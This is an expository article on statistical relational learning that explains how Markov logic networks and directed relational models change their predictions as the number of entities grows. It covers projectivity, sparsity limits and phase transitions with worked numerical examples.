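# Predicting how learned relational rules behave as the number of entities grows

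## Relational rules, and what changes when entities are added

A relational rule is a statement with variables that holds, or tends to hold, whichever individuals replace the variables. The usual example is "If x and y are friends and x smokes, then y smokes." In statistical relational learning, a branch of artificial intelligence that combines logic with probability, researchers estimate from data how strongly each rule holds. The data come from a world with some number of individuals, such as the members of one university department, and people then want to use the rule in a world with many more. Whether findings from the small world are reliable in the large one depends on how the model combines the many applications of its rules, and on which findings people want to transfer.

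### Three people

The individuals are called entities. Here they are people, but they could also be objects, nodes of a graph or software agents. The domain size, n, is the number of entities. *Domain Size Asymptotics for Markov Logic Networks* (Koponen, 2025) uses an example with n = 3. With names added, Anna and Carol smoke, Bob does not, and the only friendship is between Anna and Carol. A possible world is a complete description of this kind, which specifies every property and every relation. The part that concerns only Anna and Bob is a sub-world.

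With three people, there are three possible facts about who smokes and nine about who is friends with whom. The nine include each person paired with themselves, and count Anna–Bob separately from Bob–Anna. Each of these 12 facts can be true or false, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible worlds. With n people there are n + n² facts, so ten people give 110 facts and about 10³³ possible worlds.

A grounding is an instance of a rule with particular entities in place of the variables, such as "if Anna and Bob are friends and Anna smokes, then Bob smokes". With n people, a rule with one variable, such as "smokers get cancer", has n groundings. The friendship rule has two variables, so it has n² groundings, which is nine for three people and a million for a thousand. "Friends of friends are friends" has three variables and n³ groundings, which is a billion for a thousand people.

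Most real relations are much sparser than this. Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, compiled a database about a computer science department with 2,707 entities, such as people, courses and publications. Even after they ruled out nonsensical combinations, it had 4,106,841 possible facts, of which 3,380 were true.

### Two ways to turn rules into probabilities

A relational model is a set of rules with numerical parameters that gives a probability distribution over possible worlds for every number of entities n. The same rules and parameters apply to three people or three million.

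The Markov logic network, which Richardson and Domingos introduced, attaches a weight to each rule. The probability of a possible world ω is

P(ω) = exp( Σᵢ wᵢ nᵢ(ω) ) / Z,

where wᵢ is the weight of rule i, nᵢ(ω) is the number of its groundings that are true in ω, and Z is the sum of the same exponential over all possible worlds, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rules here are soft. A world that breaks one is less probable, not impossible.

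Suppose the friendship rule is the only rule and has weight 1.1, the value in Richardson and Domingos's illustration. In the world of Anna, Bob and Carol, all nine groundings are true, most of them trivially, because the two people are not friends. If Carol gives up smoking while Anna continues, one grounding fails, and the new world is e^1.1, or about three, times less probable than the old one. If Carol had ten smoking friends, ten groundings would fail and the factor would be e^11, about 60,000. The factor is larger, even though the weight is the same, because more groundings depend on whether Carol smokes.

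A one-variable rule on its own, by contrast, gives the same probabilities for any number of entities n. If "smokers get cancer" is the only rule, with weight 1.5, the sum in the exponent splits into a separate term for each person. A smoker then has cancer with probability 1/(1 + e^−1.5), about 0.82, whether the world has one person or a million. The probabilities depend on n only when rules relate entities to one another.

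A directed relational model generates one property or relation at a time, each with a probability that may depend on what it has already generated. In an example of Koponen's, each person smokes with probability 0.1. Each smoker then has cancer with probability 0.25, and each non-smoker with probability 0.03. Two people are friends with probability 0.2 if both or neither smoke, and 0.1 otherwise. The probability of a world is the product of the probabilities at each step. If Anna and Carol smoke and Bob doesn't, the smoking part of that product is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009. There is no overall normalizing constant Z to compute. Adding a fourth person adds new factors to the product without changing the existing ones.

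In many directed models, a single fact depends on facts about every entity, so the model must aggregate them. Poole, Buchman and colleagues, in *Population Size Extrapolation in Relational Probabilistic Modelling*, give the example of a party that is fun for x if x knows at least one sociable person there. Their model starts from −5, adds 10 for each sociable acquaintance, and converts the total z into a probability with the function 1/(1 + e^−z). The probability that the party is fun is 0.007 with no such acquaintance and 0.993 with one. If the same weighted formulas are put into a Markov logic network, the two models give the same probability that x has fun when everything else about the party is known. When some of it is unknown, their probabilities generally differ, because the directed model normalises separately for each state of the facts that fun depends on, while the Markov logic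 network normalises once over all possible worlds.

The two formalisms therefore differ in more than notation. Koponen proved that, once the language contains at least one property, each can express distributions on large domains that the other cannot. This result covers Markov logic networks whose rules contain no "for all" or "there exists". For example, whether Anna has influenza affects whether Bob has it, and vice versa. A model whose only property is "has the flu" cannot put these two facts in an order, but a Markov logic network does not need one.

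### A fixed rule with a moving prediction

In most of statistics, predictions about existing cases do not change just because more cases become available. *Inference, Learning, and Population Size* (Jaeger and Schulte, 2018) gives the example of a model that makes predictions about 100 independent cases. Learning that another 1,000 cases are available does not change those predictions, because the cases are independent. In relational data, the new entities may be related to the existing ones, and their mere presence can count as evidence.

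Take an infection. Each other person in a group passes it to x with probability 0.02, independently of the rest. Then x escapes only if all n − 1 others fail to pass it on, so

P(x is infected) = 1 − 0.98^(n−1).

This probability is about 0.17 for n = 10, 0.87 for n = 100, and about two billionths less than 1 for n = 1,000. The rule and its parameter are the same in all three cases. Domain-size drift is a change in a model's probabilities that comes only from a change in n.

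Epidemiological software uses this arithmetic, called noisy-or. *SimPLoID* (Weitkämper, Almiftah and Sun, 2023) models influenza with a 0.1 chance of infection from outside the system and a 0.8 chance from each infected contact. Someone with two infected contacts then falls ill with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964. However, the rule ranges over recorded contacts, not the whole population. If x has five contacts whatever the size of the town, and each transmits with probability 0.02, the risk is just under 0.10 in both a village and a city. To predict the drift, one therefore has to know both n and how the number of groundings that apply to x grows with n, which depends on the town.

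Drift may be exactly right in the infection example, if people really do all mix with one another. Jaeger and Schulte give an example where it looks plainly wrong: predictions about the 100 members of a Facebook group should not change because Facebook as a whole gained 1,000 users in the last hour. *Probabilities of the Third Type* (Weitkämper, 2022) gives a numerical example of this second kind. In a population of 1,000, 100 people have property R and 100 have property Q, and the model lets the probability of Q depend on how many people have R. Fitting the weight on a sample of 100, with ten people of each kind, gives the correct probability of 10%. In the full population, the model adds up that same negative weight 100 times instead of ten and predicts Q with a probability below one in a billion, although the true share is still 10%. The prediction fails because the model uses the number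 of people with R, while the example assumes that the proportion is what stays constant. The mathematics alone can't distinguish this case from the infection example, so the modeller needs knowledge of the subject to tell them apart.

### What "does it carry over?" can mean

The question of whether a rule carries over to a world with more entities can mean four different things, and their answers may differ.

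Under the strictest version, if we take m people out of n and ignore the others, the distribution over their properties and relations must be the same as in a world that contains only those m. The choice of people does not matter if the model is exchangeable, meaning that it gives the same probability to worlds that differ only in which entity has which name. Models that always pass this test are called projective. The infection rule fails it because x is infected with probability 0.02 in a world of two people and 0.87 in a world of a hundred. Other models fail only slightly. *The generalised distribution semantics and projective families of distributions* (Weitkämper, 2022) describes a model in which a person takes up smoking either spontaneously, with probability 0.2, or through the influence of a friend who smokes. Someone alone in the world smokes with probability 0.2, and adding a second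 person raises this to just under 0.21 with the paper's parameters.

One can ask what limit a probability approaches as n grows, instead of requiring it to stay the same. Under the infection rule, the probability converges to 1. If a limit exists, then from some size onward the probability in one world is a good estimate for every larger world. That size can be large. The infection rule needs 229 people to come within 0.01 of the limit, so a study of ten people would be badly misleading. A limit may also not exist. Tousinejad and Koponen (2026), in *Random coloured digraphs defined by a Markov logic network*, studied networks with one property, one relation and rules in two variables, which are about as simple as relational models get. In some of these networks, every statement of first-order logic has a probability that tends to 0 or 1. In others, all the probabilities converge, but some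 converge to values in between. In the rest, at least one statement has a probability that never converges. They also found rules for which an arbitrarily small change in the weights can move the network from one kind of behaviour to another. This is a problem for weights learned from data, which are only approximate.

Both of these questions are about the model alone, so we can answer them without knowing whether the model is accurate. Accuracy also depends on how the larger world behaves. If an epidemic really follows the infection rule, a model with that rule drifts enormously but is right at every n. Size generalization means staying accurate on inputs with more entities than any in training. Related concepts for language models are length generalization (longer sequences) and compositional generalization (new combinations of familiar parts).

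A basic obstacle is that several rules may fit the small world equally well. Ejaz and Bareinboim (2026), in *Relational Structural Causal Models*, illustrate this with traffic. Under one rule, a car tends to brake if any of the signals that control it tells pedestrians to walk; under another, it tends to brake if an odd number of them do. When each car has at most one signal, the two rules give identical data, so collecting more cannot distinguish them. But if a car has two signals, both on "walk", and no pedestrian is crossing, it brakes with probability 0.8 under the first rule and 0.2 under the second. Ejaz and Bareinboim prove that for any model and any collection of observed scenes, some rival model agrees on all of those scenes and disagrees on a given unseen combination of objects. Predicting the unseen case therefore requires assuming something about the causal structure in advance,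 and most of their paper is about which assumptions suffice.

In *Dimension-Free Scaling Laws for Size Generalization*, Tahmasebi and Weber (2026) assume that a single rule governs all sizes for functions of sets and graphs, and ask how many training examples of one size it takes to be accurate at every larger size at once. The answer depends on how quickly the influence of complicated, high-order interactions decays. If it decays only polynomially, the error at the training size falls as a power of the number of examples N, but the guaranteed error across sizes falls only as a power of log N. If both exponents are one, for example, cutting the error from its level at 1,000 examples to a tenth of that takes 10,000 examples at the training size and 10³⁰ across sizes. They prove a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can avoid this gap. Good results at the training size are then weak evidence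 about larger sizes, even though the rule is the same. The gap closes if the influence of high-order interactions decays exponentially and fast enough.

Finally, we may want to predict what a group does as a whole. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, simulated groups of language-model agents that meet in pairs, choose one of two words, and score points when their choices match. For the words "straight" and "gay", a single agent based on Meta's Llama 3.1 leaned towards "straight". Only groups of six or more reversed this and favoured "gay". Before the simulations, Flint and colleagues had extracted the model's choice probabilities for every possible state of an agent's memory, so each agent followed the same rule at every group size and only the number of agents differed. The reversal came from repeated interaction,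 and testing one agent, or four, would not have revealed it.

The consequences are more serious when agents share a resource they can exhaust. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested fixed strategies from Google's Gemini for using a common resource. The strategies worked in small groups but failed catastrophically in large ones.

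## When a small world behaves exactly like part of a larger one

A model is projective if its predictions about a few entities stay exactly the same however many others exist. Statisticians worked with the concept before anyone applied it to relational rules, and mathematicians can now describe every projective model. Their description suggests that projective models are poorly suited to epidemics or friendships.

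### The definition, tried on three random graphs

Write Pₙ for a model's distribution over possible worlds with n entities. To restrict Pₙ to m of those entities, take each possible world of the m and add up the probabilities of all the n-entity worlds that contain it. An exchangeable model is projective if, for every m < n,

Pₙ restricted to m entities = Pₘ.

The simplest example is a network in which any two people are friends with a fixed probability p, independently of all other pairs. If p is 0.2 and Carol joins Anna and Bob, she can be friends with both of them, only Anna, only Bob, or neither. The probabilities of these four cases add up to 1, so Anna and Bob are still friends with probability 0.2.

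In a very different example from Jaeger and Schulte, a coin toss decides whether everybody is friends with everybody or nobody is friends with anybody. The toss settles every part of the network in the same way, however large the network is, so this model is projective too. Yet if we learn that Carol and Dan are friends, we can be certain that Anna and Bob are. Entities in a projective model can therefore depend heavily on one another, as long as entities we know nothing about make no difference.

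If the probability of a friendship is instead θ/n, people have about θ friends however large the world is. With θ = 5, the probability is 0.05 among 100 people and 0.005 among 1,000, so the model is not projective. But changing the parameter removes the mismatch, since 100 people taken from the 1,000 look just like a world of 100 with θ = 0.5. Jaeger and Schulte call a family of models structurally projective if, for every parameter θ and every m < n, some θ′ makes Pₘ with θ′ equal to the restriction of Pₙ with θ. In this example the rule keeps its form and θ′ = θm/n, so its user has to know both sizes.

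Even full projectivity guarantees that a probability stays the same as the world grows only for statements about named entities, such as "Anna and Bob are friends". "Anna has a friend" depends on everyone else in the world. If each pair of people are friends independently with probability p = 0.02, the probability that Anna has a friend rises from 0.17 among ten people to 0.86 among a hundred. The calculation is the same as for the infection rule, even though this model is projective.

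### Why counting triangles breaks the match

In *Consistency under sampling of exponential random graph models*, Shalizi and Rinaldo (2011) examined a family of models popular in the study of social networks. The probability of a network has the same form as in a Markov logic network, which generalises these models to several relations, but the exponent contains weighted counts of patterns instead of true groundings. These patterns include friendships and triangles (three people who are all friends). Researchers rarely observe a whole network, so they usually fit the weights to the part they have and then interpret them as facts about the whole. This presupposes that the same weights can describe both.

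Shalizi and Rinaldo proved that the family is projective if and only if it meets a condition they call separable increments. Suppose that newcomers join an existing network. For any given rise in the counts, the number of ways to attach the newcomers that produce that rise must be the same whatever the existing network looks like.

Friendship counts pass the test because, when Carol joins Anna and Bob, the possibilities are the same whether or not Anna and Bob are friends: she can add no friendships in one way, one in two ways, and two in one way. Triangle counts fail because one of Carol's four options completes a triangle if Anna and Bob are friends, but none does if they aren't.

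Suppose the model counts only triangles of friends, with weight 1.1. Two people cannot form a triangle, so Anna and Bob on their own are friends with probability 1/2. If we add Carol, the worlds in which Anna and Bob are friends have a total weight of 3 + e^1.1, about 6, and the others have a total weight of 4. Adding Carol therefore raises the probability to 0.6, even though we know nothing else about her.

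The general proof has the same structure. Summing over all the ways to attach newcomers multiplies the weight of each existing network by a factor, which projectivity requires to be the same for every network. If the factors are equal for every choice of weights, the numbers of ways that determine them must also be equal.

The same argument excludes counts of any pattern that involves more than two people. The only usual network specifications that remain are those in which each pair's relation is independent of every other pair's, given known characteristics of the people such as their age or group. Shalizi and Rinaldo consider this independence "sociologically extremely implausible", since two people with a common friend are friends more often than shared characteristics can explain. The theorem still applies if the weights vary with n, because one can move the scaling factor from the weight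 into the count, and the rescaled count then has to pass the same test.

As one remedy, they suggest that an analyst assume a triangle model for the whole network and treat everyone outside the sample as missing data, though it may be unclear how many people are missing. If the network is observed repeatedly, the analyst can instead model how it changes from one date to the next. Triangles cause no trouble in such a model because it conditions on the earlier network.

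### Rules that pass on sight

For logical rules, Jaeger and Schulte found conditions that one can check by looking at the variables. They considered Markov logic and two directed formalisms, relational Bayesian networks and ProbLog. In a relational Bayesian network, each relation has a formula that gives its probability from other facts. ProbLog is a programming language that combines random facts with definite if-then rules.

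| Formalism | Sufficient condition | A rule that meets it | A rule that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relational Bayesian network | No function that combines the influence of many entities | Two red nodes have a link with probability 0.7, two black nodes with 0.4, other pairs with 0.05 | Each red node linked to x gives x a property with probability 0.2 |
| Markov logic network | All the relations and properties in a rule have the same variables | Link(x,y) and Link(y,x), weight 0.8 | Link(x,y) and Red(x) and Red(y), weight 1.2 |
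| ProbLog | Every variable in the "if" part also appears in the conclusion | Link(x,y) if Red(x) and Red(y) | R(x) if Q(x,y) |

The failing ProbLog rule comes from *An asymptotic analysis of probabilistic logic programming* (Weitkämper, 2021). Under this rule, R(x) is true if Q(x,y) holds for at least one y, so each additional entity gives R(x) another chance to be true. Weitkämper also proved that, for this kind of language, any projective program is equivalent to one that meets the condition.

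The conditions for the two directed formalisms are equivalent. In the model, a fact about x and y may depend only on facts about x and y. Influence in the other direction is unrestricted, so a node's colour can affect its links with every other node.

Markov logic has no directions, so a rule that connects colours with links also makes every possible link relevant to the colours, and a larger world has more possible links. The condition therefore holds only if a node's colour is independent of its links to other nodes. Jaeger and Schulte call their example that meets the condition somewhat synthetic and leave open whether more natural ones exist.

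One might hope to rescue Markov logic by choosing a new weight for each size. Jaeger and Schulte proved that this can fail, which means that Markov logic is not even structurally projective. Their counterexample has a single rule, which we can read as "x smokes and x is friends with y", with weight w. Suppose we know that neither Anna nor Bob counts the other, or themselves, as a friend. If they are the only two people, the rule has no true grounding that involves Anna, so she smokes with probability 1/2 for every value of w. Each further person is a possible friend. If Anna smokes, the two possibilities for that friendship have a total weight of 1 + e^w, compared with 2 if she does not. Her odds of smoking are therefore

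((1 + e^w) / 2)^(n−2).

With w = 1 and 12 people, the probability is 0.998. In the two-person world every weight gives 1/2, so no weight can reproduce this. Relational Bayesian networks fail a similar test. Rescaling the weight can at best keep some predictions stable.

### Balancing the weights

The condition for Markov logic turned out to be stricter than necessary. Malhotra and Serafini's *On Projectivity in Markov Logic Networks* gives the exact condition for rules with at most two variables. Each entity has a type, which is a full description of it apart from its relations to other entities, such as "smoker". For two types i and j, let fᵢⱼ be the total weight of all the ways an entity of type i and an entity of type j can be related. The network is projective if and only if fᵢⱼ is the same for every pair of types.

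The rule "if x and y are friends and x smokes, then y smokes" fails this criterion at weight 1.1. Friendship between two people has four possible cases: neither counts the other as a friend, only the first does, only the second does, or both do. If both people smoke, or neither does, the rule's two groundings for the pair hold in all four cases, so each case has weight e^2.2, or about 9, and the total is about 36. If only one smokes, a grounding fails in the two cases where the smoker counts the non-smoker as a friend. The weights are then about 9, 9, 3 and 3, for a total of about 24. Adding a person therefore multiplies a world's weight by more when the newcomer can match most of the people already there, so worlds in which people are alike become more probable relative to mixed ones.

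Adding a rule that multiplies the weight by 1.5 for each pair in which exactly one person smokes corrects the imbalance by raising 24 to 36, and the model becomes projective. This also changes what the model means, because each person now smokes with probability 1/2, independently of everyone else, and friendships then form depending on who smokes. Smokers still tend to have friends who smoke, but summing over the possible friendships no longer changes how many people are likely to smoke.

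Malhotra and Serafini proved that every projective Markov logic network with two variables is equivalent to what they call a relational block model, and vice versa. In a relational block model, each entity's type is drawn independently, and the relations between each pair are then drawn according to their two types. In one of their examples, nodes have one of two colours with equal probability, and a link has probability 0.9 between nodes of the same colour and 0.1 otherwise. A Markov logic network can express this model, even though its rules mix colours with links and so break Jaeger and Schulte's condition.

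Since the totals must be exactly equal, ordinary training will almost never produce a projective network. The learning algorithm has to impose the equality, and Malhotra and Serafini warn that for many sets of rules it may hold only when the weights are zero. They recommend fitting a relational block model directly, which can give the training data at least as high a probability as any projective two-variable network can.

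### The hidden numbers behind every projective model

Block models do not exhaust the possibilities. They cannot produce the network in which one coin toss makes everybody friends or nobody, for example. Jaeger and Schulte (2020), in *A Complete Characterization of Projectivity for Statistical Relational Models*, described all projective models at once, by means of hidden random numbers between 0 and 1. Each entity draws one, each pair of entities draws another, and so does each larger group, up to the number of places in the largest relation. One more number belongs to the world as a whole. Whether a relation holds is a fixed function of these numbers. For a symmetric friendship between i and j,

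Friends(i,j) is true if and only if f(U, Uᵢ, Uⱼ, Uᵢⱼ) = 1,

where U is the number for the whole world, Uᵢ and Uⱼ belong to the two people, and Uᵢⱼ belongs to the pair.

If f is 1 whenever Uᵢⱼ is below p, each friendship exists independently with probability p. If f is 1 whenever U is below 1/2, the result is the coin-toss network. In a block model, Uᵢ and Uⱼ determine the types of i and j, and those types determine how small Uᵢⱼ must be for f to be 1.

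Such models are projective because removing Carol from the world removes only her numbers and leaves those of Anna and Bob unchanged. It is harder to show that there are no other projective models. *Projective families of distributions revisited* (Weitkämper, 2022) makes explicit that each projective model corresponds to exactly one exchangeable distribution over a world with infinitely many entities. A theorem due to Aldous, Hoover and Kallenberg then supplies the functions. *Bayesian Models of Graphs, Arrays and Other Exchangeable Random Structures* (2013) presents a version in which a relation with d places uses one number for each non-empty subset of the places, so a pair uses three numbers and a triple uses seven.

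Some small worlds cannot be part of any such infinite one. For example, a model of two people can make it certain that exactly one of them smokes. This cannot hold for every pair among three people, since at least two of them must either both smoke or both not smoke. Jaeger and Schulte's theorem also determines which distributions over small worlds can arise as the frequencies of sub-worlds in much larger ones.

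Hidden numbers make projective models more capable than the conditions on variables suggest. Such a model can rule out cycles, paths of arrows that lead back to their starting point, by letting arrows run only from lower to higher values of Uᵢ, even though the absence of cycles looks like a property of the whole world. Jaeger, Longa and colleagues, in *A Simple Latent Variable Model for Graph Learning and Inference*, trained a projective model on 100 acyclic graphs of three to seven nodes. They then gave it some of the arrows in a graph twice as large as any in training and had it predict others. For one pair of nodes, it assigned an arrow a probability of 0.34 in one direction and 0.001 in the other.

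Proposition 7.1 of the 2020 paper was wrong, though the paper's characterization still holds. The proposition stated that, in models without the shared number U, one newcomer's relations to an existing group are independent of another's once we know everything about the group. Weitkämper reports that Jaeger and Schulte corrected this in the same year, and he gives an example of how such independence can fail. Suppose a hidden trait makes Anna like either everyone or no one. If she likes one newcomer, Bob, she also likes another, Carol, and we could not have learned this by observing Anna alone.

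### Projective networks cannot be sparse

Let p be the probability that two people are friends when they are the only people in the world. In a projective model they are still friends with probability p in a world of n, and exchangeability gives every other pair the same probability. There are n(n−1)/2 pairs, so the expected number of friendships is

p · n(n−1)/2,

and each person has p(n−1) friends on average. This leaves only two possibilities. Either p is zero and nobody ever has a friend, or the number of friends grows in proportion to the population. A projective model that gives people ten friends each in a town of 1,000 gives them about 10,000 each in a city of a million.

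The hidden numbers can make some people more popular than others and one world denser than another, but they cannot change this average. This restriction is stronger than the ban on triangle counts because it holds no matter which rules the model uses.

One option is to give up projectivity and keep structural projectivity, as the model with probability θ/n does. Another is to redefine exchangeability. *Completely random measures for modelling block-structured sparse networks* notes that the usual notion is incompatible with the power-law pattern of many real networks, in which a few nodes have very many links and most have few. It builds on a 2014 proposal by Caron and Fox, who used a different notion of exchangeability that permits this pattern.

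### When the model receives a database

So far the model's only input has been the size of the world. In many applications it also receives data, such as a list of who works with whom, and has to predict only the remaining relations. Weitkämper extended the definition to this case. A model is projective if its predictions about any m entities stay the same when we cut the database down to the entries about those m. The main results still hold, including the representation by hidden numbers.

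Input data make sparse predictions possible. Suppose that colleagues are friends with probability 0.5 and other people never are. Someone with ten colleagues has five friends on average, whatever the size of the world. The density argument no longer applies, because the database distinguishes pairs of colleagues from other pairs.

The usual infection rule for epidemics still does not satisfy the extended definition, although Weitkämper mentions the spread of a disease over a known contact network as a typical application of models with input data. If Anna has five recorded contacts, her risk is just under 0.10 in both a village and a city, but it falls to zero if the database is cut down to Anna alone. An epidemiologist would be content with a prediction that ignores everyone except Anna's contacts, but projectivity requires her risk to stay the same even when those contacts are removed.

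Whether a model is projective can also depend on which facts are input and which are output. A block model that generates colours first and links afterwards is projective. But if the links are given and the colours must be predicted, Anna's link to Carol is evidence about Anna's colour, so removing Carol from the database changes the prediction for Anna. Weitkämper defines a stronger property, σ-projectivity, for models that stay projective when some of their relations are given as input.

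### What the exact match is worth

The clearest benefit of projectivity is that it reduces computation. To find the probability that Anna and Bob are friends given that both smoke, one can build the model for just those two people. With one property and one relation, there are 64 possible worlds for two people, compared with about 10³³ for ten. Exact inference in typical relational languages becomes intractable as the domain grows, but in a projective model the computation needed depends only on the entities mentioned in the question and the evidence. Jaeger and Schulte add that this helps when the domain's size is unknown, as with the social network of a single person. Projectivity also helps with estimating parameters from a sample, though it is not sufficient by itself.

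A projective model saves computation only by letting us ignore unseen entities. Jaeger and colleagues proved that computing the probability of one fully specified graph can be NP-hard, even in a simple projective model with hidden types. Suppose there are three types, and only nodes of different types can be linked. A graph then has a probability above zero exactly when its nodes can be coloured with three colours so that no two linked nodes share a colour. Deciding whether such a colouring exists is a standard NP-hard problem.

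They also tested whether a projective model generates realistic graphs at sizes it was not trained on. Their model had three parameters, and the test used artificial graphs made of two dense communities. They measured how far the number of communities in the generated graphs differed from the number in the test graphs, with 0 meaning a perfect match. The projective model's error was 0.02 at the training size and 0.00 at larger sizes, up to eight times the training size. DiGress, a neural graph generator with about 4.6 million parameters, had an error of 0.00 at the training size and 0.53 at twice that size, and ran out of memory on larger graphs. However, the task suited the projective model because the graphs were built with a fixed probability of a link within a community.

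Results on graphs from a real citation network were mixed. At the largest size, the projective model matched the radius of the graphs much better than DiGress, with an error of 0.05 against 1.05. But its error for the diameter, the greatest distance between two nodes, had grown from 0.47 to 1.73 at that size, while DiGress had an error of 0.40. Jaeger and colleagues left out grid-like graphs because they are sparse and no projective model can represent them.

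Projectivity is therefore a good assumption when outsiders are irrelevant and the number of relations grows with the number of pairs, or when a database already contains the sparse part of the structure. It is a poor assumption when entities affect each other through chains of contacts, or when people can maintain only a limited number of friendships. In those cases a projective model gives the same answer at every size, and that answer may be wrong at nearly every size.

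Much of the later work requires less than an exact match. *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression* (2021) drops the requirement that probabilities stay constant so that rules can involve any number of entities, and requires only that the probabilities converge to meaningful limits. *Projectivity in Statistical Models*, Shalizi's online notebook on the subject, suggests another relaxation, in which the distance between Pₘ and the restriction of any larger Pₙ must stay below a bound that shrinks to zero as m grows. The infection rule fails the exact test badly in small groups but would pass this one. If each of 1,000 people infects each of the others with probability 0.02, the chance that adding any number of outsiders would change which of the 1,000 are infected is below two in a million.

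## How probabilities drift in models built from weighted rules

Few useful Markov logic networks are projective, so the probabilities they assign usually change as entities are added. How a fact's probability changes depends largely on how many groundings contain that fact. The effect is easiest to see in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A probability of 1/2 has log-odds of 0, and 0.99 has log-odds of about 4.6.

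With the rest of the world held fixed, the log-odds of a fact are the weighted count of true groundings when the fact is true minus the weighted count when it is false. If a rule contains a variable that the fact lacks, it has a separate grounding for every entity that can replace this variable, and each grounding can shift the log-odds by the rule's weight. The total shift can then grow in proportion to the number of entities, n, which takes the probability towards 0 or 1 exponentially fast.

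### A rule about holidays

In *Scaling the weight parameters in Markov logic networks and relational logistic regression*, Weitkämper (2021) studied a network small enough to solve completely. Its only rule is P → R(x), with a positive weight w. P is a fact about the world as a whole, such as "today is a public holiday", and R(x) is a property of an individual x, such as "x is at home".

If P is false, all n groundings are true no matter who is at home. Each of the 2ⁿ possible worlds then has weight e^(wn), which makes a total of (2e^w)ⁿ. If P is true, each person contributes a factor of e^w when at home and 1 when out, so the total is (1 + e^w)ⁿ. The probability of P is its share of the two totals:

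Pr(P) = 1 / (1 + (2e^w / (1 + e^w))ⁿ).

The fraction inside the brackets is greater than 1 for every positive w, so Pr(P) tends to 0. Person a is at home with probability e^w/(1 + e^w) on a holiday and 1/2 on any other day, so Pr(R(a)) tends to 1/2.

| n | Pr(P), w = 0.1 | Pr(P), w = 1 | Pr(P), w = 5 | Pr(R(a)), w = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.38 | 0.022 | 0.001 | 0.505 |
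| 100 | 0.008 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻³⁰ | 0.500 |

With this rule, the model implies that large towns have fewer holidays, which is presumably not what anyone who writes the rule means. This happens because a holiday lowers the weight of every world in which people are out of the house, while an ordinary day leaves all the worlds at full weight, and each new person doubles the number of worlds.

The weight determines how fast the probabilities change as the group grows, but it doesn't affect their limit. If 30% of days are holidays and we fit w to a group of five people, we get w ≈ 0.37. With the same weight, the probability of a holiday for a group of fifty is 0.0002. Adding a second rule that favours holidays would correct the result at only one group size. With w = 1, each person lowers the log-odds of P by 0.38, so a bonus of 3.8 from this rule brings Pr(P) back to 1/2 at n = 10 but leaves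 the log-odds at about −34 at n = 100.

The drift persists even if we observe who is at home. The log-odds of P are then −w times the number of people who are out, so they still grow in magnitude with n if the proportion who are out stays the same.

R(a) occurs in only one grounding, so no large sum builds up for it. Its limit is still independent of w because P almost certainly becomes false, and the rule then has no effect on who stays at home. Weitkämper points out that earlier demonstrations mostly concerned facts that themselves had an unlimited number of connections, whereas R(a) is affected through its single neighbour, P. If the rule is reversed to R(x) → P, the probability of P tends to 1 and that of R(a) still tends to 1/2.

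Koponen finds the rules in such demonstrations somewhat contrived because they have no obvious intuitive meaning. The objection is fair for this example, but probabilities also drift under the friendship rule.

### Opposite limits from nearly equal weights

Poole and colleagues analysed a slightly richer network that also has one fact about the whole world, Q, and one property, R(x). As an illustration, let Q be "the village fair goes ahead" and R(x) be "x volunteers". The rules are Q with weight α₀, "Q and not R(x)" with weight α₁, "Q and R(x)" with weight α₂, and R(x) with weight α₃. Writing σ(z) for 1/(1 + e^−z) and summing over worlds as before, we get

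Pr(Q) = σ( α₀ + n · ln[ (e^α₁ + e^(α₂+α₃)) / (1 + e^α₃) ] ).

The numerator adds up one person's two possibilities when the fair goes ahead, and the denominator adds them up when the fair does not. The paper prints the denominator as e^α₃, which cannot be right, because Q would then not have probability 1/2 when all the weights are zero. The holiday rule is the special case in which α₁ = −w and the other weights are zero.

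The log-odds of Q are a straight line in n. If the logarithm is positive, the probability of the fair approaches 1 as the village grows, and if it is negative, the probability approaches 0. Poole and colleagues call the change from one to the other a phase transition. In their example, the log-odds of Q start at −2, each volunteer adds 2 and each non-volunteer subtracts 1. They vary α₃, which makes volunteering more or less common, and find the transition near α₃ = 0.7. This value matches the rules in an earlier workshop paper, *Aggregation and Population Growth*, by Poole, Buchman and colleagues. Those rules use "Q or R(x)" and "Q or not R(x)", which shifts α₃ by 3. On that scale the exact value is 2 − ln(1 + e), or about 0.687.

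Poole and colleagues compared weights of 0.66 and 0.73. With one villager, the fair goes ahead with probability 0.118 under the first weight and 0.122 under the second. These probabilities become 0.10 and 0.15 with ten villagers, and 0.006 and 0.95 with two hundred. Someone estimating the weight from small villages would need very precise data to know whether the model predicts that the fair is likely or unlikely to go ahead in a large one.

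The transition also restricts what the network can express. Near it, a person volunteers with probability 0.67 if the fair goes ahead and 0.09 if it doesn't. In a large village one of these outcomes is almost certain, so the overall probability of volunteering jumps from 0.09 to 0.67 as α₃ crosses the transition. Exactly at the transition it is 0.16, and no value of α₃ makes 30% of people volunteer in the limit.

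A directed model avoids this difficulty because the modeller can specify that each person volunteers with probability 0.3. The fair then depends on the volunteers by the same formula as before, but the volunteers do not depend on the fair. The probability of Q rises from 0.18 with one villager to a peak of about 0.26 with 18, then falls to 0.21 with 80 and about 0.01 with 1,000. Poole and colleagues had expected it to move steadily in one direction in this model as well.

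Each person changes the log-odds by an average of 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1, which favours cancellation. But the number of volunteers varies by chance, by an amount that grows with the square root of n. This variation is sometimes enough to overcome the initial −2 in a small village, but in a large one the average shift of −0.1 per person adds up to outweigh it. If we replace the number of volunteers by its average, the peak disappears and the probability only falls as n grows.

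The two kinds of model can also agree on a small population and disagree strongly on a larger one. In another example from Poole and colleagues, the log-odds of Q start at −4.5, each person with property R adds 1, and each person without it subtracts 1. In the directed model, R has probability 0.7. They chose the free weight in the Markov logic network so that both models give Q a probability of 0.02 when n = 1. At n = 10, the network gives Q a probability of 0.92 and the directed model gives 0.45. In the network, Q and R each make the other more probable, and this feedback strengthens as the number of people grows.

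### How coding choices become predictions

Some drift depends on choices that modellers hardly notice. In the workshop paper, Poole and colleagues consider three theories of when a person is happy: when at least five friends are kind, when at least half are kind, or when at most five are unkind. For people with ten friends, all three make the same predictions. For people with twenty friends, the theories require at least five, ten and fifteen kind friends respectively.

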